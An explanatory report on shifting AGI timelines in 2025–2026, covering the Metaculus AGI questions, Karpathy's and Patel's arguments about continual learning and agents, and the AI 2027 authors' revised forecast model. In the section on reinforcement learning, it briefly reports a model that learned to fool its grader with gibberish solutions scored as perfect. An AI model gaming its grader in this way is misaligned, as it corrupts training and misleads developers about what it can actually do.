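# The lengthening of AGI forecasts in late 2025: Metaculus, Karpathy and the AI 2027 authors

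## The Metaculus AGI questions and how far they moved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Timelines shortened at the start of 2025, but by the end of the year many forecasters gave later dates than they had in the spring. In 2026 many of them moved their dates earlier again. One of the most cited records of these shifts is a pair of questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy.

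Timelines are hard to compare because forecasters predict different things. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives an example. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would outperform humans at all occupations by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two milestones to be the same.

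Forecasters also report different statistics. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. Suppose someone puts 10% on 2027, 20% on 2028, 15% on 2029 and then 5% on each year after that. The mode is 2028, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%. AGI forecasts nearly always have a long late tail like this, so the mode usually comes before the median, and a headline that confuses the two can suggest a delay or an acceleration when no forecast has changed.

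Many timelines also rely on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects mostly software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled human, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, cites METR's rule of thumb that a model completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon every time, a third sometimes, and a third never. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an employer could leave the model to work alone for ten hours.

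A new kind of model shortened AGI timelines in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering. They learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model makes many attempts at a math or coding problem and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that an automatic check marks correct. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts the hope that this skill would carry over to messier work that can't be checked automatically. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years off. In April a small group of forecasters published AI 2027, a very widely read scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and an "intelligence explosion"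 follows.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus. On questions about when an event will happen, each user draws a probability curve over dates. Metaculus combines the curves into a community prediction with a median and two quartiles (the dates by which the crowd gives the event a 25% and a 75% chance of having happened).

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so recent forecasts count for far more than old ones. With this weighting, about √N users must update to shift a question with N forecasters substantially. The harder AGI question had about 1,800 forecasters in late 2025, and √1,800 is about 42. A few dozen active users can therefore move a date that newspapers report as the view of the whole crowd.

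Metaculus gives less weight to forecasts that haven't been updated recently, but most of them still count toward the aggregate. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime, which works well for a question that runs a few months. The easier AGI question opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so by default a forecast on it lasts eighteen years.

Metaculus is not a prediction market, though people often call it one (Wiblin does). Traders on a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price is the forecast. Manifold has such a market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder Metaculus question's criteria, though its traders use play money. Metaculus users stake nothing. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right motivate them. The distinction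 matters here because a trader who thinks a market price is out of date can profit by correcting it, while an out-of-date forecast on Metaculus stays unchanged until the user who made it returns to update it.

Neither AGI question has resolved, so Metaculus has no track record in forecasting AGI. Metaculus reports that its community prediction beat more than 97% of entrants in a large annual forecasting contest in both 2023 and 2024, but those questions resolved within about a year, and forecasters learned from the results.

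### What would count as AGI

Both questions define AGI through a list of tests, and a single unified system has to pass all of them. Metaculus numbers the easier one 3479, and a user listed as Anthony wrote it: *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A weakly general system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a text conversation;
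- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns that take common sense to resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

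The harder one is number 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of its criteria from March 2026. A general system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges know to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robot hardware;
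- average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across dozens of academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

Several of these conditions are far from what people usually mean by AGI. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a single video game from 1984. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so on a literal reading of the SAT condition, it could ace the test and still not qualify. Assembling the model Ferrari tests robotics, so question 5121 would stay open until a robot could do it, even if an AI could already do every desk job in the world.

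Other tests demand too little. Leading models already scored about 90% on the multiple-choice questions by the end of 2024, and neither list requires a system to hold a job or get better at one through experience, the ability that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others found missing in the autumn of 2025. Strictly, then, each date below is a forecast for whichever test on a peculiar list takes longest to pass. It is unknown how many users forecast the literal list and how many forecast "AGI" in some sense of their own.

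### The readings

The table collects readings from saved copies of the Metaculus pages and from reports made at the time. "Years away" is the time from the date of the reading to the median of the general AI question, calculated for this report.

| Date of reading | General AI: median | General AI: quartiles | Years away | Weakly general AI: median | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
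| December 2024 | 1 Jan 2032 | Jul 2027 – Apr 2043 | 7.0 | Oct 2026 | Metaculus |
| January 2025 | 25 Jul 2031 | Jun 2027 – Sep 2041 | 6.5 | 11 Dec 2026 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | Oct 2026 – Apr 2038 | 5.1 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2033 | – | about 8 | 2027 | AISafety.info |
| 30 October 2025 | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028 – Jun 2045 | 7.6 | 17 Oct 2027 | Anthony |
| 29 January 2026 | Nov 2033 | – | 7.8 | – | Wiblin |
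| February 2026 | Apr 2033 | – | 7.2 | Feb 2028 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | Sep 2032 | – | 6.5 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | Feb 2033 | Mar 2029 – Jun 2041 | 6.7 | 23 Jun 2028 | Metaculus |
| 26 July or 26 October 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 | 4.0–4.3 | 3 Sep 2027 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 Apr 2030 | – | 3.4 | – | Metaculus |

(Two records disagree about the month of the second-to-last copy. The lower quartile of the weakly general question in that copy is 23 September 2026, which would already have been in the past by late October. That slightly favors July.)

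The forecast on the general AI question moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in late January 2026, when Wiblin recorded the episode. He called this a 2.5-year extension, though it is closer to 2.3 years, and said it fairly reflected the mood in the AI industry.

The median moved unevenly between these endpoints. It first fell to April 2030 in February 2025, then moved roughly three years later in about five months, reaching 2033 by July. After that it changed little, from June 2033 at the end of October to November 2033 at the end of January 2026. There is no reading between those two, so we can't tell how forecasters responded to the release of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

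Most of the lengthening on Metaculus came before OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 in August and Karpathy's interview in October, and it overlapped with the months when AI 2027 was getting most of its attention. This fits badly with the usual account, which Wiblin also gives, that sentiment turned in the second half of 2025 as the limits of reasoning models became apparent. Metaculus users may have seen the problems early. Alternatively, the February reading may have been a blip. If a few dozen users can shift the median, a burst of excited visitors after o3 could have pulled it down, and it could have drifted back over a quieter few months. Without February, the readings show a much milder rise of a year or two over the whole of 2025.

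The 2.3-year shift is small compared with the spread of the crowd's forecast. In January 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from 2027 to 2041, a range of 14 years.

### How much of the shift was automatic

A forecast can get later just because time passes. If a forecaster put some probability on AGI arriving in 2025 and the year ends without it, the forecaster has to move that probability to later years, which makes the median later too. The following estimate of this effect is the author's own calculation.

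Suppose F(t) is the probability, as of January 2025, that AGI arrives by date t, and p is the probability that it arrives during 2025. After a year without AGI, the probability of arrival by t becomes (F(t) − p) / (1 − p). The new median is the date at which this equals one half, or equivalently F(t) = (1 + p) / 2. If p was 5%, the new median is the old 52.5th percentile, and if p was 10%, it is the old 55th.

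In January 2025 the median was 25 July 2031 and the upper quartile was September 2041, so the 25 percentage points between them covered about ten years, or 0.4 years per point. Linear interpolation then gives a shift of about one year for p = 5% and about two years for p = 10%. Wiblin's figures imply a total shift of 2.3 years.

Linear interpolation overstates the effect because it treats every year from 2031 to 2041 as equally likely, whereas a forecast with a long tail puts more probability on the years just after the median than on those a decade later. The 25 percentage points just below the median covered only about four years. With more probability in the years near the median, the median moves less to cover another 2.5 points. A lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, closely fits all three January quartiles and gives shifts of about 0.6 and 1.3 years. The same curve puts about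 9% on 2025, so the larger figure is probably the better guess.

The passage of time alone could account for about half of the lengthening that Wiblin reported. This assumes that users return and remove the probability they had assigned to the year that has passed. Many will not, and stale forecasts are rarely withdrawn on this question, so the real effect would be smaller. The passage of time also explains little of the jump between February and July 2025, accounting for about half a year of a roughly three-year move by the lognormal method.

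The pattern is clearer in the weakly general question, whose median stayed about two years away. It was 1.9 years away in January 2025, 2.0 in October 2025, about 2.0 in February 2026 and 2.0 in June 2026. Over those seventeen months, the median date became a year and a half later. Forecasters would produce this result if they thought each year brought the same chance of success, around 30%, and kept thinking so as the years passed. A chart of their median date would show a steady delay, even though none of them had become more pessimistic about the pace of AI.

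### Later than before reasoning models?

Wiblin also makes a stronger claim, that by the end of 2025 forecasts were later than they had been before reasoning models existed. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. In 2023 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a median of October 2031 for the general AI question, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier, and January 2026 for the weakly general one. By early 2026 the medians were 2033 and February 2028. The claim therefore holds for the calendar dates on both questions, which were about two years later.

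Measured in years remaining, the change is milder than Wiblin's wording suggests. In 2023 the crowd forecast AGI for October 2031, around eight years away, and in January 2026 it forecast November 2033, a little under eight years away. The crowd therefore expected AGI to be about as far off as it had before reasoning models, which is striking after three years of rapid progress. A forecast from the summer of 2024, just before o1, would be a fairer baseline than one from 2023.

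### The reversal in 2026

By July 2026 Wiblin was describing the January episode as perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because programmers had been changing their minds about AI agents since December. His own timelines had shortened by about a year. The Metaculus median for general AI took longer to shorten. On 20 June 2026 it was still in February 2033, later than the March median. It then dropped to November 2030 and, in the weeks after 10 November, to 29 April and then 15 April 2030. That last date is within two weeks of the February 2025 median, but it is now almost two years closer.

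Each month that passes without AGI automatically pushes the median later. When the median instead moves nearly three years earlier in under six months, forecasters have changed their views by more than the difference in dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, the institute repeated for the first time an AGI question it had put to the panel in the summer of 2025. Because the users who drive the Metaculus median come and go, LEAP's design is better for finding out whether informed people changed their minds over the year. But the two surveys would miss a temporary change in the autumn if the panelists lengthened their forecasts in October and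 shortened them again by spring.

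## Karpathy's "decade" and the argument from continual learning

Much of the talk about longer timelines in the autumn of 2025 followed an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. On 17 October he spoke for over two hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel titled the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, but Karpathy's own ten-year estimate was for something slightly different.

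Some people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Karpathy expected a decade of agents instead. He asked listeners to picture an agent as an intern they might hire. He used Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and was impressed by them, but he said nobody could employ them as interns yet. They weren't intelligent enough, were bad at operating a computer, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing this would take about ten years. The programmer Simon Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, noticed that he and Karpathy defined "agent" differently.

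Karpathy gave no separate date for AGI, which he defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. His ten-year estimate came from intuition rather than a model. He had spent about 15 years watching people in AI make predictions, and he thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. Averaging it out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me."

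Karpathy also wasn't lengthening a forecast. He didn't mention giving up an earlier date, and he may have held the same view for years. The Chinese outlet AI寒武纪, in *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, summarizes a talk in which he said that agents, like self-driving cars, are easy to demonstrate but take ten years to turn into products. The outlet presents the talk as recent, but it probably dates from 2023, because Karpathy says in it that OpenAI has no lead over independent developers in building agents. If so, he was saying "ten years" in both 2023 and 2025, much as the Metaculus crowd kept predicting that weakly general AI was two years away.

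### Nanochat and self-driving

Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code covering every step of building a small ChatGPT-like chatbot. Agents helped with boilerplate and with rewriting one component in Rust. He knew Rust less well, but he had tests and a Python version to check the result against. He called the agents "not net useful" on the core of the project. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added defensive code he didn't want and used outdated functions.

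Patel pointed out that if models are worst at code nobody has written before, they are worst at the research they would have to automate in scenarios like AI 2027. Karpathy agreed and said this was part of why his timelines were longer. This is thin evidence for a decade, because it comes from one expert's experience of using the models available that autumn on a deliberately unusual program.

Self-driving shaped his intuitions more. A truck at Carnegie Mellon drove itself in 1986, and Karpathy took a flawless ride in a Google car around 2014, yet in 2025 he still didn't consider the problem solved. He calls the work in between a "march of nines", because each step in reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, takes the same amount of work. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years.

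Patel objected that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, and that a company can deploy another copy of a model without building another car. Karpathy granted the second point, saying bits are "a million times easier" than the physical world. He was less sure about the first, because he didn't know how much of this language models provide without further work. He also thought that serious software has little tolerance for error, since one bad mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

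Both examples rest on the assumption that AI will keep advancing at its past pace. Karpathy once rebuilt a 1989 neural network with 33 years' worth of newer algorithms, which halved its error rate. Reducing it further took more data and computation. He concluded that everything has to improve together, and he expected the ten years after 2025 to change AI about as much as the ten years before. He also expected economic growth to stay near 2% a year, as it had through the arrival of computers and smartphones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, suspected that the real disagreement was over the pace of progress. He saw no reason for the two decades to look alike, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research.

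### The reaction, and Karpathy's change of mind about coding

Fortune (2025) reported that the technology world reacted immediately, with one chief executive writing that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. But Karpathy had told Patel that he didn't know of any overbuilding, and that he expected people to use all the computing capacity then under construction.

In a follow-up post, which Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy described his timelines as "5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at San Francisco AI parties, but optimistic compared with those of the growing number of AI skeptics. He added that ten years to AGI ought to sound very optimistic. Mowshowitz divided ten years by five to ten and concluded that people at those parties expect AGI in one or two years. His own circle expected it in four to ten. He found it crazy how far the mood could shift when nothing had happened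 and the opinions weren't very different from earlier ones.

Karpathy's complaint about hype has since received a partial test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow. Leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but only a little: you would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18. That means multiplying their timelines by one to three, far less than Karpathy's five to ten. (Todd scored near-term progress, of course, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2035.)

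Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions reversed, according to a January post that The Decoder reported. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He attributed the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity.

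The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal of his October view that agents "just don't work". He had reversed his view on coding, but in October he had been talking about agents that could do an intern's job, and in these later remarks he gave no new date for those agents or for AGI.

In May 2026 Karpathy took a job that bears more directly on his doubts about automated research. He joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the huge training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he will build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Seven months earlier, one of his reasons for expecting slow progress had been that models failed on code for this kind of research.

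### What a model remembers

Karpathy's list of missing abilities included continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training, as a person does on the job. Patel considers its absence the main obstacle to AGI.

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The context window holds the instructions, documents and conversation from the current session. As the model reads each token (a word or part of a word) in the window, it stores intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache, which it uses when it writes. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago. A model's answers about a book are roughly right when it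 relies on its weights alone, and much better when the relevant chapter is in the context window.

Patel quantified the difference using the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.07 bits of weights per token. In the context window, each token adds about 320 kilobytes to the cache, or 2.6 million bits, roughly 35 million times as much. Storage isn't the same as knowledge gained, but the gap may help explain why a model can pick things up so well within a session.

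When a session ends, the model loses its cache, and it starts the next session from the same weights as before. Karpathy thinks people have a further step, perhaps during sleep, in which the brain distills the day's experience into something permanent. The equivalent for a model would be to review what happened, generate practice material from it, and train on that. The training might change only a small set of additional weights for each user.

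The obvious way to build this runs into a problem Karpathy calls silent collapse. When a model is asked to reflect on a book chapter, its answer looks reasonable, but if it is asked ten times, the ten answers are nearly the same. Training a model for long on such narrow output of its own makes it worse. He didn't think the problem was necessarily fundamental, but he hadn't seen anyone solve it.

Mowshowitz doubts that continual learning is a distinct ability. He sees the gap as one of sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that in theory you can put everything a model needs to remember in the context window.

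### Patel's argument

Patel made his case in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) and again on 2 December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). His argument starts with what jobs require.

At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel sees the whole disagreement in this exchange. He argues that each lab prepares its slides differently, that building a training pipeline for every small task in every lab would never be worthwhile, and that people are valuable because they don't need one. He concludes that no set of skills trained in advance can automate even a single job.

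Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* answers the June essay, but its objection applies to both. He argued that companies would reorganize work around what models can do instead of waiting for a model that could fill a human's role. He also pointed out that Patel is exceptionally good at an unusual job, and that most hours of office work are much less specialized. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. He said that models did worse at software tasks than humans given three hours, and that this was because the models were poor agents or got confused. Karpathy's account of December fits that explanation, since none of the improvements he listed was an ability to learn.

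Patel bases his claim that models don't keep what they learn on his own experience using them. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. The model's suggestions for an essay became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but that improvement was lost by the next session. He compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving notes for the next one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could already summarize a long session and continue from the summary, but it would then undo hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

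Mowshowitz thought most of this could be fixed by keeping a file of good examples to show the model, or by writing a comment in the code explaining why an improvement is there. Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. These fixes might well work for Patel's transcripts, but a person using the examples and comments still has to notice which lessons are worth keeping. Patel's point was that his human editors do that themselves.

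Patel then points out that the labs pay for large numbers of practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but not for the countless skills specific to one company.

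This is the weakest step in the argument. A lab that expected human-like learning in three years would still want to sell a model next quarter that can use Excel. The spending is good evidence that the labs didn't expect such learning within months, but we can infer little from it about whether they expected it by 2028 or 2030.

### How much reinforcement learning teaches

In those practice environments, models learn through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning is a terrible method, though better than the alternatives, and calls it "sucking supervision through a straw". If three out of 100 attempts at a math problem succeed, training reinforces every step of those three, including any mistaken ones.

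A right-or-wrong verdict carries little information, at most one bit however long the attempt was. When only three attempts in 100 succeed, the average is about 0.2 bits per verdict. The problem grows as tasks get longer. Patel pointed out in June that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job.

A person would look back and ask which steps had helped. Labs have tried to imitate this by having a second model grade partial solutions, but with enough training the first model learns to fool the grader. Karpathy described a model that suddenly appeared to have solved math completely, but its solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader scored as perfect. Greenblatt is less troubled because he thinks people also learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. AIs are worse at judging their own work and learn less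 from each adjustment, but he sees these as shrinking differences of degree.

Patel quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning computation would have to increase about 1,000,000-fold to produce a gain comparable to one GPT generation. Ord pieced the estimate together from OpenAI's published charts, and it is rough because OpenAI had published so little. Patel wrote in his June essay that training computation for leading models had been growing a little over fourfold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase would take about ten years. Labs can go faster for a while by shifting computation from other kinds of training, but they can do that only once.

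Events in 2025 partly support the pessimists. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, with METR time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. The labs scaled it up, but no very large jump followed. Progress still sped up, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

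Those horizons mostly measure software, and skill at software carried over to other work less than people had hoped. In the interview Patel remarked that accountants and consultants were seeing much smaller gains than programmers. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried examples, fine-tuning and retrieval to get models to write good flashcard prompts, a pure language task, and was never satisfied. Karpathy argued that code suits language models unusually well because it is all text and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an agent changed, while nothing comparable exists for slides. That doesn't explain the flashcards, and he admitted he had no very good answer.

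### Five to ten years

Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, the way learning from context did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and labs were still improving that ability five years later. He predicted that in 2026 labs would release something they called continual learning. He thought this would be real progress, but that matching humans might take another 5 to 10 years. He gives little reason for that range beyond the comparison with learning from context.

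His forecast barely moved between the two essays. In June he would have taken an even bet on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and on 2028 for AI that handles his small business's taxes from start to finish. His December 2025 estimate of five to ten years runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, which includes 2032. He wrote in June that building his podcast tools had already lengthened his timelines.

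Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, appeared on the podcast on 25 November. Patel introduced the episode with Sutskever's remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is close to Patel's own complaint that models can't learn from experience and then generalize as people do.

Some people think continual learning could emerge from training. Nobody programmed language models to learn from context, and they acquired that ability in training because it helped them predict text. If labs rewarded models for success over many sessions, models might learn to keep notes or fine-tune themselves. Karpathy was doubtful when Patel suggested this, because a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same point. His objection doesn't quite address the suggestion, since a model that had learned to keep good notes would start by reading them. Ethereum co-founder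 Vitalik Buterin gives long timelines a good deal of weight, but thought this limitation might last only until someone found a trick to overcome it, as happened with reasoning.

In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, gave a 50% chance that continual learning would be solved by the end of 2028. In his scenario, the early solution is crude, with developers fine-tuning the model every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly come from its work in the real world. Patel likes a similar idea, in which many copies of an AI do different jobs and pool what they learn. He expects this to be the main source of improvement once AGI exists.

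Kokotajlo and Patel disagree most about whether AI needs human-like learning before it can automate AI research. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate coding without such learning and then speed up the research that produces it, so an advance that seems due in 2032 would arrive years early. Greenblatt likewise expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best humans. Patel finds this "super implausible" because the automated researcher would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century, while lacking learning abilities that children have.

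Kokotajlo's first step looks more plausible than it did in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that agents now delegate hours of work to other agents. But code volume is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor. Kokotajlo discussed the question with the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, in an episode Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040.

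## The revised forecasts of the AI 2027 authors

Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts moved later during 2025. He and Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027 and belong to the small research group behind it. They define AGI as Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians in the table come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

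| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April and January, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half, if a bare year means the middle of that year. Both had previously shortened their forecasts by much more. Kokotajlo's implied median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and the lengthening only returned it to about where it had been in mid-2024.

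Kokotajlo made his largest revision in August 2025, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had just lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, because reinforcement learning hadn't produced the very large jump that some people expected. Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's post and agreed with its direction, but gave somewhat different numbers. It is unclear how much of his revision came from the conversation.

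Lifland revised his forecast for other reasons. In July he corrected mistakes in the group's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he revised his forecast again after seeing early results from a replacement model.

### How 2027 became a missed prediction

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predictions. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The authors had moved their dates by less than the coverage suggested.

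When the scenario came out, neither man's median forecast was 2027. On launch day, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the same effect to *AI 2027*.

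The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared this old mode with the date the new model gives when every parameter has its median value. That date is neither a mode nor a median forecast, and it can differ a good deal from the median of many simulations. It also came from Lifland's parameters, the default on the group's website, but the papers presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

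### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Project published its new model on 30 December 2025. The model first forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. According to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the calculation starts with METR's time horizons and extends the trend forward. The forecaster then has to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

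A straight extrapolation leaves out three things, and the model adjusts for each:

- Computing power, staff and investment can't keep growing at recent rates, which should slow the trend.
- AI already helps with AI research and should help more as it improves, which should speed the trend up.
- Each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before. The authors expect AI eventually to beat humans at coding tasks of any length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never gets there, because it is always finite, so they prefer a curve that grows faster than exponentially.

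The model produces a range of dates by running many simulations with different parameter values, some based on data and the rest guessed.

The stage of the model after the Automated Coder concerns "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this, and can also do all the coding, is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends largely on whether AI's taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median parameters, and if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

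### Counting the doublings

The best models at the end of 2025 had an 80% horizon of about half an hour, meaning they succeeded four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That is about 12,000 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 13.6 times. It would reach one working year after about 12 doublings.

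The table turns those doublings into dates, counting from the end of December 2025 and assuming steady exponential growth. Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time at 5.5 months in December and at 4 months the following April.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working year | 12.0 | Mid-2031 | End of 2029 |
| Three working years | 13.6 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

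Tripling the requirement from one year to three adds only six to nine months to the forecast, while the doubling time matters much more. But the plausible range for the requirement is far wider. Kokotajlo asked whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, or nearly five years at the slower pace.

### The shape of the curve

Critics had objected that the results of the group's April 2025 model depended heavily on the assumed growth curve. For example, if the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes, say, 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches three working years in mid-2029 instead of early 2032.

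The time horizon also becomes infinite in the summer of 2030, because the infinitely many doubling times add up to 5.5 / 0.1 = 55 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date. A model limited to one-second tasks at the end of 2025 would reach an infinite horizon at the same time, as long as its first doubling also took 5.5 months. So a forecaster who assumes this kind of curve has decided much of the forecast before looking at how capable today's models are.

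Kokotajlo tested his own forecast by replacing its faster-than-exponential curve with a pure exponential. With his other parameters unchanged, this delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With doublings every four months, which fitted the recent data better, the exponential gave 2030. He preferred the faster-than-exponential curve on theoretical grounds but was nervous about relying so much on one trend.

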